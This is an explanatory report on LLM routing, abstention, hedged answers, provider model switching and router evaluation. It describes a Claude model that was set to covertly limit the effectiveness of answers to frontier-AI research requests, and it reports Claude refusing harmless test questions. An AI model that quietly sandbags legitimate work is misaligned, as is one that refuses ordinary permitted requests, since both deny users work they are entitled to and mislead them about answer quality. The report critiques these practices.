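OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance that favours expressing doubt. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave published in May 2024, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The February 2025 version added a rule of thumb that the model should express uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is.

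OpenAI's ranking is useful but incomplete, because the system has to choose before it is clear whether the answer is right. It also ranks declining to answer above giving a hedged wrong answer, which is correct only if errors are expensive. In the treaty example, if users catch half the errors, a wrong answer with a warning costs $2.70 on average when an error costs $5, so declining for $2 is better. When an error costs $1, the wrong answer with a warning costs only $0.70, which is less than declining.

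The ranking also conflicts with what users say they like. Nahar and colleagues found that people preferred even a confident wrong answer to no answer. A company that trains its models on user ratings therefore partly trains them against such a ranking.

These documents cover what a model writes. In a product with several models, the router or cascade may have the only reliable confidence score, and the designer has to pass it to the model writing the answer. Steyvers and colleagues did this by prompting the model twice, first for an answer and its confidence, then for an explanation with suitable wording. Adding a fixed hedge before the finished answer takes less compute, but it can leave "I'm not sure" above a paragraph that sounds completely certain.

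### Three ways to word the same doubt

Suppose the system answers that the tax rate on the pension is 15%. Its estimate that this is right is 55%, and it couldn't open the current text of the treaty. It could add one of these:

- **A generic disclaimer:** "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information."
- **A number:** "Confidence in this answer: 55%."
- **A reason and a next step:** "I'm not sure the rate is still 15%, because I couldn't open the current treaty. Before you file, check the pensions article on your tax authority's website."

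The disclaimer is the easiest warning to add, and the result on the law school questions suggests that it can help someone who is new to the product. Users can't tell from it whether a particular answer is reliable, so it is reasonable as a permanent background notice but inadequate as the only warning on an answer that has a 45% chance of being wrong.

A numeric confidence score has the least support. A single score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the model or were right. The puzzle experiment, which had the best results for confidence displays, used words instead of percentages. If the scores are well calibrated, a number may suit professionals who see many similar cases and can learn what 55% means in practice, but most chatbot users don't have that experience.

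The evidence best supports the third form, though no experiment has tested it as a whole. First-person hedges at the start of an answer made people more accurate. Giving reasons made occasional refusals more acceptable, and may do the same for warnings. People who recognise an error often can't correct it, and the next step addresses that problem.

The hedge should name the doubtful part of the answer, so that the user doesn't reject the whole answer because of one figure. The answer should be short, since extra length raises trust without making the answer more reliable. The system should take the reason for the doubt from its own records, such as a search that returned nothing, because a model asked to explain its doubt may invent a plausible reason.

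When the system doesn't know why the answer is doubtful, it can give a shorter warning: "I'm not sure this is right. Please check the rate with your tax authority before you use it." If the estimated chance that the answer is correct were 40% instead of 55%, and an error could lead to a penalty, it would be better to leave out the rate and say, "I couldn't confirm the current rate. It is in the pensions article of the treaty, which your tax authority publishes online."

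## Telling the user that a different model answered

In their help pages and release notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek describe switching models because of cost, a usage limit, a safety check or the retirement of an old model. None of these documents describes switching because a model is unsure of its answer.

The closest example is the router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, it based the choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it partly on "measured correctness", so its choices partly reflected which model tended to be right. But it chose before either model answered, so doubt about an answer couldn't cause a switch.

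### ChatGPT

GPT-5 replaced ChatGPT's menu of models with a single system, which angered many regular users. Fortune (2025) quoted William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, who suggested that OpenAI might simply have become more open about routing. Outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had also used a router. OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes and brought back the older GPT-4o, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported.

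The next kind of switch was for safety. In early September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

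This differs from the usual silent fallback because the new model could be stronger than the one it replaced, but the user still hadn't chosen it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 2025 describe a rule change under which GPT-5 Instant would answer users in distress who had selected Auto or any non-reasoning model. Someone who had deliberately gone back to GPT-4o could therefore get a different model in the middle of a difficult conversation. Telling users "when asked" helps only those who already suspect a switch, and because the switches were temporary, those users also had to ask at the right moment.

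In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the reason as "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, suggests two others:

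- **Waiting:** A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer.
- **Cost:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the Plus plan. Those models are expensive to run.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* took the second view and argued that OpenAI was counting on many users not to check which model they had. The change made the free product more predictable, since one model now answered by default. It probably also made some answers to hard questions worse, because few free users had chosen a reasoning model themselves before the router began doing it for them.

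Most of the switches that OpenAI documented in 2026 happen when a user reaches a limit. From March, GPT-5.4 mini took over when paying users had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, although they couldn't select the mini model themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October, describes two more:

- After a user reaches a Thinking limit, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model".
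- On the $200 Pro plan, ChatGPT switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its Medium setting when the user reaches the weekly limit.

ChatGPT shows when the allowance resets, if that information is available. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention a notice of the switch itself, though users may see one in practice.

OpenAI has handled limits differently in other products. In late 2025 its coding tool Codex began offering users a smaller model when they had used 90% of their five-hour allowance, so they could decide whether to switch before the limit interrupted their work. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro subscribers to a mini model when they reached their limit for voice conversations.

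### Claude

In June 2026 Anthropic faced a dispute over a safeguard that users couldn't see. The system card for Claude Fable 5, the document that describes the model and its safety measures, disclosed that the model would recognize requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. The policy was public, but a user who received a weaker answer couldn't tell that the policy was the reason.

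After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, and it had wanted to release the model quickly. It also said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and affect fewer legitimate requests. Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and customers using Anthropic's programming interface (API) receive a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

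A label with the model's name might not have solved the original problem. If Fable 5 gives a deliberately weaker answer, "Answered by Fable 5" is accurate, but the user still doesn't know that the answer is worse than usual. Users need to know about any deliberate reduction in quality, whether or not the model changes.

Of the three companies, Anthropic has the most complete disclosure. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, its help page for the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that when a safety check causes a fallback, the user sees a notice and the response carries the name of the model that answered. The disclosure matters because a file or a search result can set off the check, so what users typed may give them no reason to expect a switch.

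Automatic switching is on by default. If the user turns it off, the conversation pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. On the API, automatic switching is off by default. The customer receives a response that gives the reason for stopping, and another model answers only if the customer has set that up.

The design still has two drawbacks for users. After a switch, the less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user remembers to switch back, even for questions that would never have caused a fallback. Customers who pay by use may also pay twice. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even if the block comes before any output, and then charges separately for the fallback answer at the second model's rates.

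### DeepSeek

On September 10, 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash and announced that it would phase out V4 Pro, an older and larger model. From September 14, it would send every API request for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash and charge the lower Flash price. DeepSeek (2026) said that the new model had come out ahead on performance, cost and speed in tests by several parties.

The switch never took effect. DeepSeek announced in its *Change Log* that, "in response to user demand", it would keep V4 Pro available after that date on the same billing terms. It did redirect the names of two retired models, V4 Flash and V4 Flash Vision Exp, to V4.1 Flash.

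DeepSeek doesn't explain why users objected. One possible reason is that V4.1 Flash, though better than V4 Pro on several tests of coding and agents, did worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. DeepSeek reports that it scored 37% without tools, or 39% on the text questions alone, compared with 43% for V4 Pro. A customer with similar questions could have lost accuracy even though the replacement was better overall. Some customers had probably also adapted their prompts and tests to V4 Pro. Because DeepSeek announced the change beforehand, users could object before it affected their products.

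### Why the model's name is not enough

An accurate label gives the user little idea of how reliable an answer is, because the same model can be almost certain to get a simple sum right but will probably get a question about a foreign pension wrong. Tariq and Guinan's tests showed that a higher price doesn't guarantee a better answer either.

The same name can also refer to different models. In ChatGPT, "GPT-6" means GPT-6 Sol at settings from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra at the Pro setting. In late October 2026, OpenAI's release notes listed GPT-6 Luna for free users, while its help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna.

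Some API names always point to the newest version of a model. On October 17, 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind "deepseek-flash". The new model scored 43% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, up from 37%, and 42% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, up from 31%. Customers got a better model without changing anything, but they needed to recalibrate any confidence thresholds they had set for the old one.

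A company can also change how much work a model does while keeping its name. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light settings because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake, so people who had asked for longer thinking got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on February 4.

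A useful record for developers includes the model's name, exact version and settings. Most other users need something simpler, such as "a smaller model answered this", with a separate warning if the answer is doubtful.

### How hard a silent switch is to detect

Users can't reliably tell from one answer that the model was switched, since a weaker model often gives a good response. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in resellers, which offer models from several companies through one interface. *KBF* (2026) points out that a reseller can charge for an expensive model, send some or all requests to a cheap one and keep the difference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of undisclosed downgrades and billing discrepancies at such services, and notes that a switch can result from a configuration mistake as well as from dishonesty. These findings don't cover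 the companies' own products.

An auditor has to compare many responses with those expected from the advertised model. Substitution is especially hard to detect when the reseller uses another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether individual responses are unusually unlikely to have come from the advertised model. When a cheaper model handled 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

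False accusations are a serious problem. An honest provider may add its own instructions to the user's prompt, which changes the model's writing, and *AgentProv* (2026) found that this could make text-based tests reject the correct model. Its method is based on which tools a model calls instead, and it detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

Customers can run such audits if they send thousands of requests, but someone with one question about a pension can't. If a cheaper model handles one request in ten at random, a user who asks 20 questions has an 88% chance of getting at least one substituted answer and can't tell which answers were substituted. Most people depend on the provider to tell them when a different model answered.

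### When the provider and the user want different models

In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) analyzes the incentives as a game between a provider and a subscriber. The provider has a standard model and a reasoning model that is slower, more accurate and more expensive. The provider moves first, deciding which model to try and how often to escalate if the standard model fails. After each failure, the subscriber either tries again or gives up.

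The user pays a fixed subscription, so the only cost of another attempt is waiting. If solving the task is worth *V*, a model succeeds with probability *p*, and one attempt costs the user *t* in waiting time, the net value of an attempt is

*Vp* − *t*.

The provider pays *c* for each attempt and loses *P* if the user gives up, since a disappointed user may cancel the subscription. When users keep trying until they succeed, the provider's average cost per solved task is *c*/*p*.

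Here is an invented example with three tasks. An attempt with the standard model costs the user 10 cents in waiting time and the provider 1 cent. An attempt with the reasoning model costs the user 20 cents in waiting time and the provider 8 cents.

| Task | Value if solved | Chance of success: standard | Chance of success: reasoning | Net value of an attempt: standard | Net value of an attempt: reasoning |
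|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a program | $2.00 | 20% | 80% | $0.30 | $1.40 |
| Improve a chart | $0.50 | 10% | 50% | −$0.05 | $0.05 |
| Prove a hard theorem | $2.00 | 2% | 8% | −$0.06 | −$0.04 |

For the program, both models are worth using, so the user keeps trying whichever one they get. The standard model takes five attempts on average, which cost the provider 5 cents in total. The reasoning model takes 1.25 attempts on average, which cost 10 cents in total. The provider chooses the standard model and saves 5 cents, while the user spends an extra 25 cents' worth of time waiting.

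For the chart, only the reasoning model is worth waiting for. In Mahmood's analysis, the user will accept the standard model first if the chance of escalation after a failure is high enough, which here means at least one in three. If losing the user's task would cost the provider more than 15 cents, its cheapest policy is to escalate exactly that often, which is just enough to keep the user. That costs the provider 14.5 cents per task, compared with 16 cents for using the reasoning model from the start. The user loses 5 cents on average instead of gaining 10.

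For the theorem, neither model is worth the wait, and the user gives up after the first failure. The provider uses the standard model unless an abandoned task costs it more than $1.17. The user would prefer the reasoning model, but only by 2 cents.

Mahmood's game does not let the provider abstain. If the provider could decline the theorem immediately, the user wouldn't have to wait. Declining would also be cheaper for the provider than trying the standard model, as long as losing the task costs it less than 50 cents. So when every model is likely to fail, the user and the provider may have little reason to disagree about which model to use, and both can benefit from an honest refusal.

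Their interests can also match when the standard model is worth using and the reasoning model is too slow. This may be true for many of ChatGPT's free users. If WIRED's source was right that long waits drove people away, returning to the fast model could have suited both OpenAI and those users, even though it also saved money.

Mahmood identifies a more extreme conflict, in which a provider can save money by slowing its models until users give up. This happens when losing a task costs the provider less than solving it, which in the program example means less than 5 cents. The result is theoretical, and Mahmood doesn't show that any company does this. The incentive could disappear if users are willing to cancel, the provider offers a guarantee, or users can choose the model.

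The game assumes that users know how often the provider escalates, though Mahmood acknowledges that this is usually hidden. It also assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every attempt, but a model that has learned an outdated tax rate may keep repeating it.

For doubtful answers, the most important assumption is that the user notices when the answer is wrong. Someone who believes a wrong tax rate won't ask again or cancel, at least until the penalty arrives. In that case, the provider pays 1 cent for the standard model's answer and loses nothing. The provider therefore has the strongest incentive to use this cheaper model when users can't judge the answer, which is also when they most need to know about a switch.

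### The case for switching silently

Fallback can be very useful to users. A subscriber who reaches a limit halfway through a task can continue with a weaker model instead of waiting until next week. If a server fails, another model can answer within seconds. Most people would probably prefer a slightly worse answer to an error message.

However, these arguments support switching models, not hiding the switch. A small label under the answer doesn't slow the model down or stop the conversation, so any reason to hide the switch has to be some harm that the label itself causes.

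Telling users that a different model answered may distract them. As The Decoder points out, most users don't know that models differ in ability, and many who do can't tell which one suits a question. "GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium" will mean nothing to them. If a product chooses a model for every message and shows a pop-up at each switch, users will soon close the pop-ups without reading them. This is a good reason to use a label instead in Auto mode, where the user has already agreed to let the system choose, but a weaker reason to say nothing when the user has selected a particular model.

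A notice may also make people distrust a correct answer. If the small model correctly calculates 15% of 80, the notice "a less capable model answered this" could lead the user to recheck the result unnecessarily. Neutral wording such as "answered by the small model" should cause less alarm, and the system can reserve explicit warnings for doubtful answers.

Anthropic's original reason for not telling users was that people can probe a visible safeguard. This is somewhat persuasive for rare, high-risk requests, but it doesn't apply when the model changes because of a usage limit or a retirement. Even for safety checks, Anthropic decided that users' need to know was more important. A hidden reduction in quality also harms people whose requests the system has flagged by mistake, because they can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

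### The case for telling the user

The simplest argument for a notice is consent, because the user chose the large model and the provider substituted another. A user who knows this can wait for the usage limit to reset, rephrase the question, check the answer more carefully or use another product.

Notices also make results reproducible. Suppose a company has tested the large model and found that 10% of its answers are wrong. If the provider silently sends one request in ten to a small model that is wrong 40% of the time, the overall error rate rises to 13%. The company's engineers may spend days looking for a fault in their own prompts. Similarly, a researcher may publish results for a named model before anyone discovers that another model produced some of them.

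A change of model also matters for billing. At the treaty example's prices, 10,000 requests to the large model cost $1,000. If the small model handles a tenth of them but the customer is charged the large model's price, the customer overpays by $99. Anthropic charges for a fallback answer at the rates of the model that gave it, and DeepSeek planned to do the same for redirected requests. Users on a flat subscription don't pay per answer, but they may be paying for the plan because it includes a particular model.

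Overall, the case for notice is stronger, though the notice should depend on what the user chose and what they might do with the answer:

| Situation | Suitable notice |
|---|---|
| The user selected Auto | A label on each answer, with details for anyone who clicks on it |
| The user selected a model and reached its limit | A notice with the reason and reset time, and a choice between waiting and continuing |
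| A safety check caused the switch | A notice, a label and a way to report a mistake |
| A developer requested an exact model through an API | An error unless the developer has allowed fallback, and the exact model version in every response |
| The provider is retiring a model | Notice well in advance, with time to test the replacement |
| An agent is about to do something irreversible | A pause until the user approves the new model or the action |

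The notice should state which model answered, why, and what the user can do about it. If the user has reached a usage limit, the notice could say, "You've reached your limit for the large model, so the small model answered this. The large model will be available again at 6 p.m."

If the answer itself is doubtful, the user needs a separate warning. The system should keep that warning if the user switches back to the large model and the new answer is still doubtful.

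### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has no general requirement to tell users that a different model answered. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A provider can do that without naming the model. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or education, Article 13 also requires providers to give the organizations using them instructions that include the expected level of accuracy. Switching to a weaker model could make that information wrong.

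European consumer law is more relevant to ordinary subscriptions. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics or price in ways likely to affect their decisions. A reseller that charges consumers for one model and secretly supplies a cheaper one would have difficulty defending itself. A company that describes its fallback in the plan's terms is in a stronger position, although a description that few people could find might not be enough.

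The Digital Content Directive covers changes to a digital service during a subscription. If a change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service in line with the contract, the contract must allow it and give a valid reason. The company must also tell the consumer clearly and charge nothing extra. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the company generally has to give advance notice, and the consumer may be able to cancel. These rules could apply when a company permanently replaces a model. Whether they apply to a temporary switch at a usage limit is less clear, particularly if the contract already includes that switch.

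Both directives protect consumers, so a business that buys API access has to rely mainly on its contract. It should ask for a term requiring the provider to supply the exact model requested or return an error.

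## Testing the finished system

A router that can decline queries has no single accuracy figure. Each of Switchcraft's 9,746 test queries had one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Queries |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 7,628 |
| Correct abstention: every model would have failed | 793 |
| False abstention: some model would have been right | 85 |
| Missed abstention: every model would have failed, but the router called one | 600 |
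| Wrong choice of model: another model would have been right | 640 |

The same counts give five quite different percentages:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 7,628 / 9,746 | 78.3% |
| Accuracy with correct abstentions credited | (7,628 + 793) / 9,746 | 86.4% |
| Abstention precision | 793 / (793 + 85) | 90.3% |
| Impossible queries caught | 793 / (793 + 600) | 56.9% |
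| Selective risk | (600 + 640) / 8,868 answers returned | 14.0% |

The best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, answered 75.6% of the queries correctly and never abstained. Switchcraft beat it by 2.6 percentage points on answer accuracy and by 10.8 points with abstentions credited. The larger figure overstates the router's advantage, because a designer could put the same abstention check in front of GPT-5.3-chat. If GPT-5.3-chat had abstained on the same 878 queries, it would have scored about 83%, and Switchcraft's lead would have been roughly three points.

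The ranking of two systems can even reverse when we assign dollar costs to errors and abstentions. Suppose abstaining costs $2. If an error costs $5, the router Switchcraft costs an average of $0.82 per query, including the price of the models, and GPT-5.3-chat costs $1.23. If an error costs $1, Switchcraft costs $0.31 and GPT-5.3-chat $0.25. Switchcraft is the better choice only when an error costs more than about $1.50.

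Agarwal and colleagues count abstentions as costing nothing, on the assumption that the agent will ask the user, pass the query to a person or stop. On that basis, Switchcraft saves $3,875 per million queries compared with GPT-5.3-chat. But it also hands back about 90,000 of those queries, which someone still has to deal with. The saving is gone if that costs more than 4.3 cents per query, which pays for about six seconds of a person's time at $24 an hour.

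Pricing abstentions at zero also left more of the budget for the other queries, so the tuning process could raise the confidence threshold for choosing a model from 0.85 to 0.90. A team that sets a realistic price for abstentions should therefore retune the thresholds as well as recalculate the bill.

### What a router has to beat

Sending more queries to a stronger model usually produces more right answers, even if the router picks the queries at random. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore compared their router with one that escalated the same number of queries at random. On GSM8K, escalating 56% of problems at random would have given 43.5% accuracy, while choosing them by semantic entropy gave 52.8%. About 4% of the router's escalations replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

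This comparison leaves out the cost of the ten samples, which made the router more expensive than using the large model alone.

Commercial routers have done badly against random choice. Wang and colleagues tested six of them in 14 settings, on 800 queries covering areas such as coding, mathematics and office work. They compared the routers with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, weighted to give the same average cost. All six routers trailed, by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, though the smallest gap could be due to chance. The researchers' own router didn't beat random choice either, and they concluded that two well-chosen models leave a router little to gain.

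*LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, similarly reports that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. These comparisons test how well a router chooses a model, so a router that does poorly on them could still be useful for recognizing queries it should decline.

The way a test counts costs can also make a router look better than it is. Wang and colleagues found that escalating the fifth of queries with the shortest expected answers gave 59.5% accuracy, only 1.6 points below escalating the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. This saves money, but a router that learns to do it will send questions with short answers to the strong model and leave difficult questions with long answers to the weak one. An evaluator can check for this by also calculating costs with every query charged at the model's average price, regardless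 of answer length.

Before building a router, a team can calculate the most that a perfect one would gain. With two models, a perfect router would beat the large model only on queries that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. These made up 8.8% of the GSM8K problems. On Pishehvar and colleagues' 96 artificial arithmetic problems, the large model got 63 right and a perfect router would have got 65, so even an excellent confidence signal could hardly have improved accuracy. Both models failed on the other 31 problems, and a system that declined to answer them would have avoided those errors, so a team should calculate the possible gain from abstention separately.

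The last control is a baseline that uses only how difficult the question looks. On the arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830, which Pishehvar and colleagues first took as a success. Then they ranked the problems by the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, both of which a few lines of code can read from the question. This ranking scored 0.839, so drawing ten samples per question had no advantage over the baseline. On GSM8K, entropy did far better than difficulty, so the samples did provide extra information there.

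Repeating the arithmetic test with the same questions and models changed entropy's score to 0.867, so the researchers disregard differences smaller than about 0.04. Small pilots are much less reliable. A combination of entropy and token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly on 15 questions, but its AUROC was 0.752 on 96 questions.

### One score for every budget

Wu and colleagues criticize two common ways of comparing routers. The first is testing them at a single threshold. In their example, two routers swapped ranks after small changes in the share of queries sent to the large model, within a range of 20% to 40%. The second is averaging performance over all thresholds, which can hide a router that does badly on a tight budget. With either method, total accuracy depends on both the router's skill and the large model's strength, so a mediocre router paired with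 GPT-5 can score well.

Researchers who compared seven signals for deciding when to send a query from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to a large one, GPT-5, recommend two tests. The first uses AUROC to measure how well the router detects the small model's errors, and the second tests the whole system separately for each kind of use. When the system could send only about a quarter of queries to GPT-5, the signals gave similar accuracy on familiar kinds of query, from 75.3% to 78.0%. They differed more when the system had to close 85% to 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models, where the best signal let Llama keep 18.5% of the queries and the worst 9.3%. A shopping site on a tight budget could therefore reasonably use any of the seven, while a medical service that needs accuracy close to GPT-5's would save noticeably more with the best one.

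AUROC doesn't replace a test at the threshold the product will use. Pishehvar and colleagues' lookup classifier ranked GSM8K problems slightly better than chance. But at its default threshold of 0.5, its decisions about whether to escalate were right 73% of the time. Never escalating would have been right 80% of the time, because escalation helped on only a fifth of the problems.

### When the labels change

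All these measures depend on labels recording which models can answer each query. Most tests get these labels from one answer per model, so a different wording or another random sample could change them. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by having six models answer five versions of each question, five times per version. The model that looked best changed between samples on 97% of GPQA's science questions, 66.5% of reading questions and 64.5% of mathematics problems.

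The effect on trained routers was much smaller than these figures suggest. Training on repeated answers improved the results in 40 of 42 comparisons, but typically by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a score that combines quality and cost. Three versions with three answers each worked nearly as well as five versions with five answers each. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing*, presented at ICML in 2026, also reports better routing on GPQA when the labels come from repeated tests with varied prompts.

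Noisy labels also make a perfect router look better than any real one could be, because its score includes answers that a model got right by luck. Chen (2026), in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, estimates that luck accounts for 12% to 36% of the reported gap between real and perfect routers. By this estimate, most of the gap reflects real opportunities to choose a better model.

Lucky guesses can hide the queries that the system should decline. Suppose six models all guess on a question with four options. The chance that at least one guesses right is 82%, so a test that takes one answer from each model will usually record the question as answerable. A router trained on that record will learn to answer it.

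Tool calls leave less room for guessing, and their labels seem more stable. In an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which used a different pool of models, each model got the same result in all 20 runs on 78% to 90% of queries. When the researchers trained Switchcraft 20 times on different splits of the data, it beat GPT-5.3-chat by at least 1.4 points every time.

### Being right every time

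A model that is right on one try may still fail when the next user asks the same thing. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that it would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row:

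| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models average 86% on the stricter measure. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon have the same score on one try but differ by more than two points when they have to be consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points over 16 tries, partly because Claude sometimes refused harmless questions.

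If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real results are better because failures cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Telling these two kinds of failure apart takes more than one run. Another attempt may fix an occasional error, but a consistent one needs a different model or tool, or an abstention.

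The test exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary questions, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Most of the errors also involved images. But the method suits any product. A team can write four versions of each important query, run the whole system several times on each version, and count how often the answer, the warning or the decision to abstain changes. It should use the live product's settings, since reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its consistent score from 80.5% to 63.1%.

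### New kinds of query

Routers can do well on a familiar test by identifying where a question comes from. If the mathematics questions in the training data are hard, a router may learn to send all mathematics to the stronger, more expensive model, even a question as easy as 15% of 80. Wang and colleagues found that most commercial routers sent nearly all the queries from each source to one model. An evaluator should therefore check whether the harder queries within each source go to the stronger model.

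It also helps to test on sources kept out of training. Wu and colleagues trained a router only on general instructions, and its AUROC on MMLU's exam questions was 0.49, no better than guessing. Adding mathematics and exam questions to the training data raised this to 0.68 without making the router worse on general instructions. On a harder exam that was not in the training data, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.48 to 0.61, which is still a weak basis for deciding when to trust an answer.

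A signal that works in one test may not work in another. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.57 on Wu and colleagues' familiar kinds of query, compared with the 0.87 that Pishehvar and colleagues found on GSM8K. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that none of the routers tested improved on the best single model on new kinds of query when cost was ignored. Switchcraft, whose abstention collapsed on Glaive, also lost its lead there over a much simpler router that looks up ten similar past queries. A team about to enter a new market should expect to start with the best single model and test again whether the router improves on it.

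### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor should ask for the raw counts behind every percentage, along with the results of the best single model and of random routing at the same cost. After that, the most useful checks are on the live system:

1. **Separate the results by user group and stakes.** Count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each group. High-stakes queries need extra sampling because they are often rare. If 2% of queries involve a payment, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them. Even if all 20 answers are right, the true error rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).
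2. **Check the queries that the system declined.** Run every model on a random sample of them, or false abstentions will never show up. Do the same for queries that the small model answered. User complaints are a poor substitute: Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LENS*, warn that selective logging, imperfect evaluation and changes over time all distort feedback from live routers.
3. **Follow the abstentions to the end.** Find out whether the user got an answer elsewhere, how long it took and who paid for it. Use these figures to replace the assumed cost of abstaining.
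4. **Compare the model requested with the model that answered.** The log should contain the exact version, the settings, the confidence score, the reason for any switch and the notice that the user saw. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results because requests for it were by then going to its successor. An auditor who looked only at the requested name would have credited the answers to the wrong model.
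5. **Find out what users did after a warning.** Record whether they opened the source, changed the answer, asked again or used it anyway. Then mark a sample of the answers to see whether users rejected the wrong ones or the right ones. On low-stakes queries, hiding the warning from a random group shows how much of this behavior the warning caused.
6. **Check the wording of right answers too.** Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 7% for OpenAI's. They didn't label the right answers, so these figures can't show whether a hedge is a useful sign of an error.
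7. **Look for thresholds that have drifted.** Each month, compare confidence scores with actual results on a fresh sample. If answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 used to be right 85% of the time and are now right 70% of the time, the threshold needs recalibrating. Some signs need no marked answers at all. A simple daily count of abstentions, for example, would have revealed how far they fell when Switchcraft moved to Glaive. Easier queries could explain part of such a change, so the next step is to mark a sample and see how many impossible queries the system still catches.
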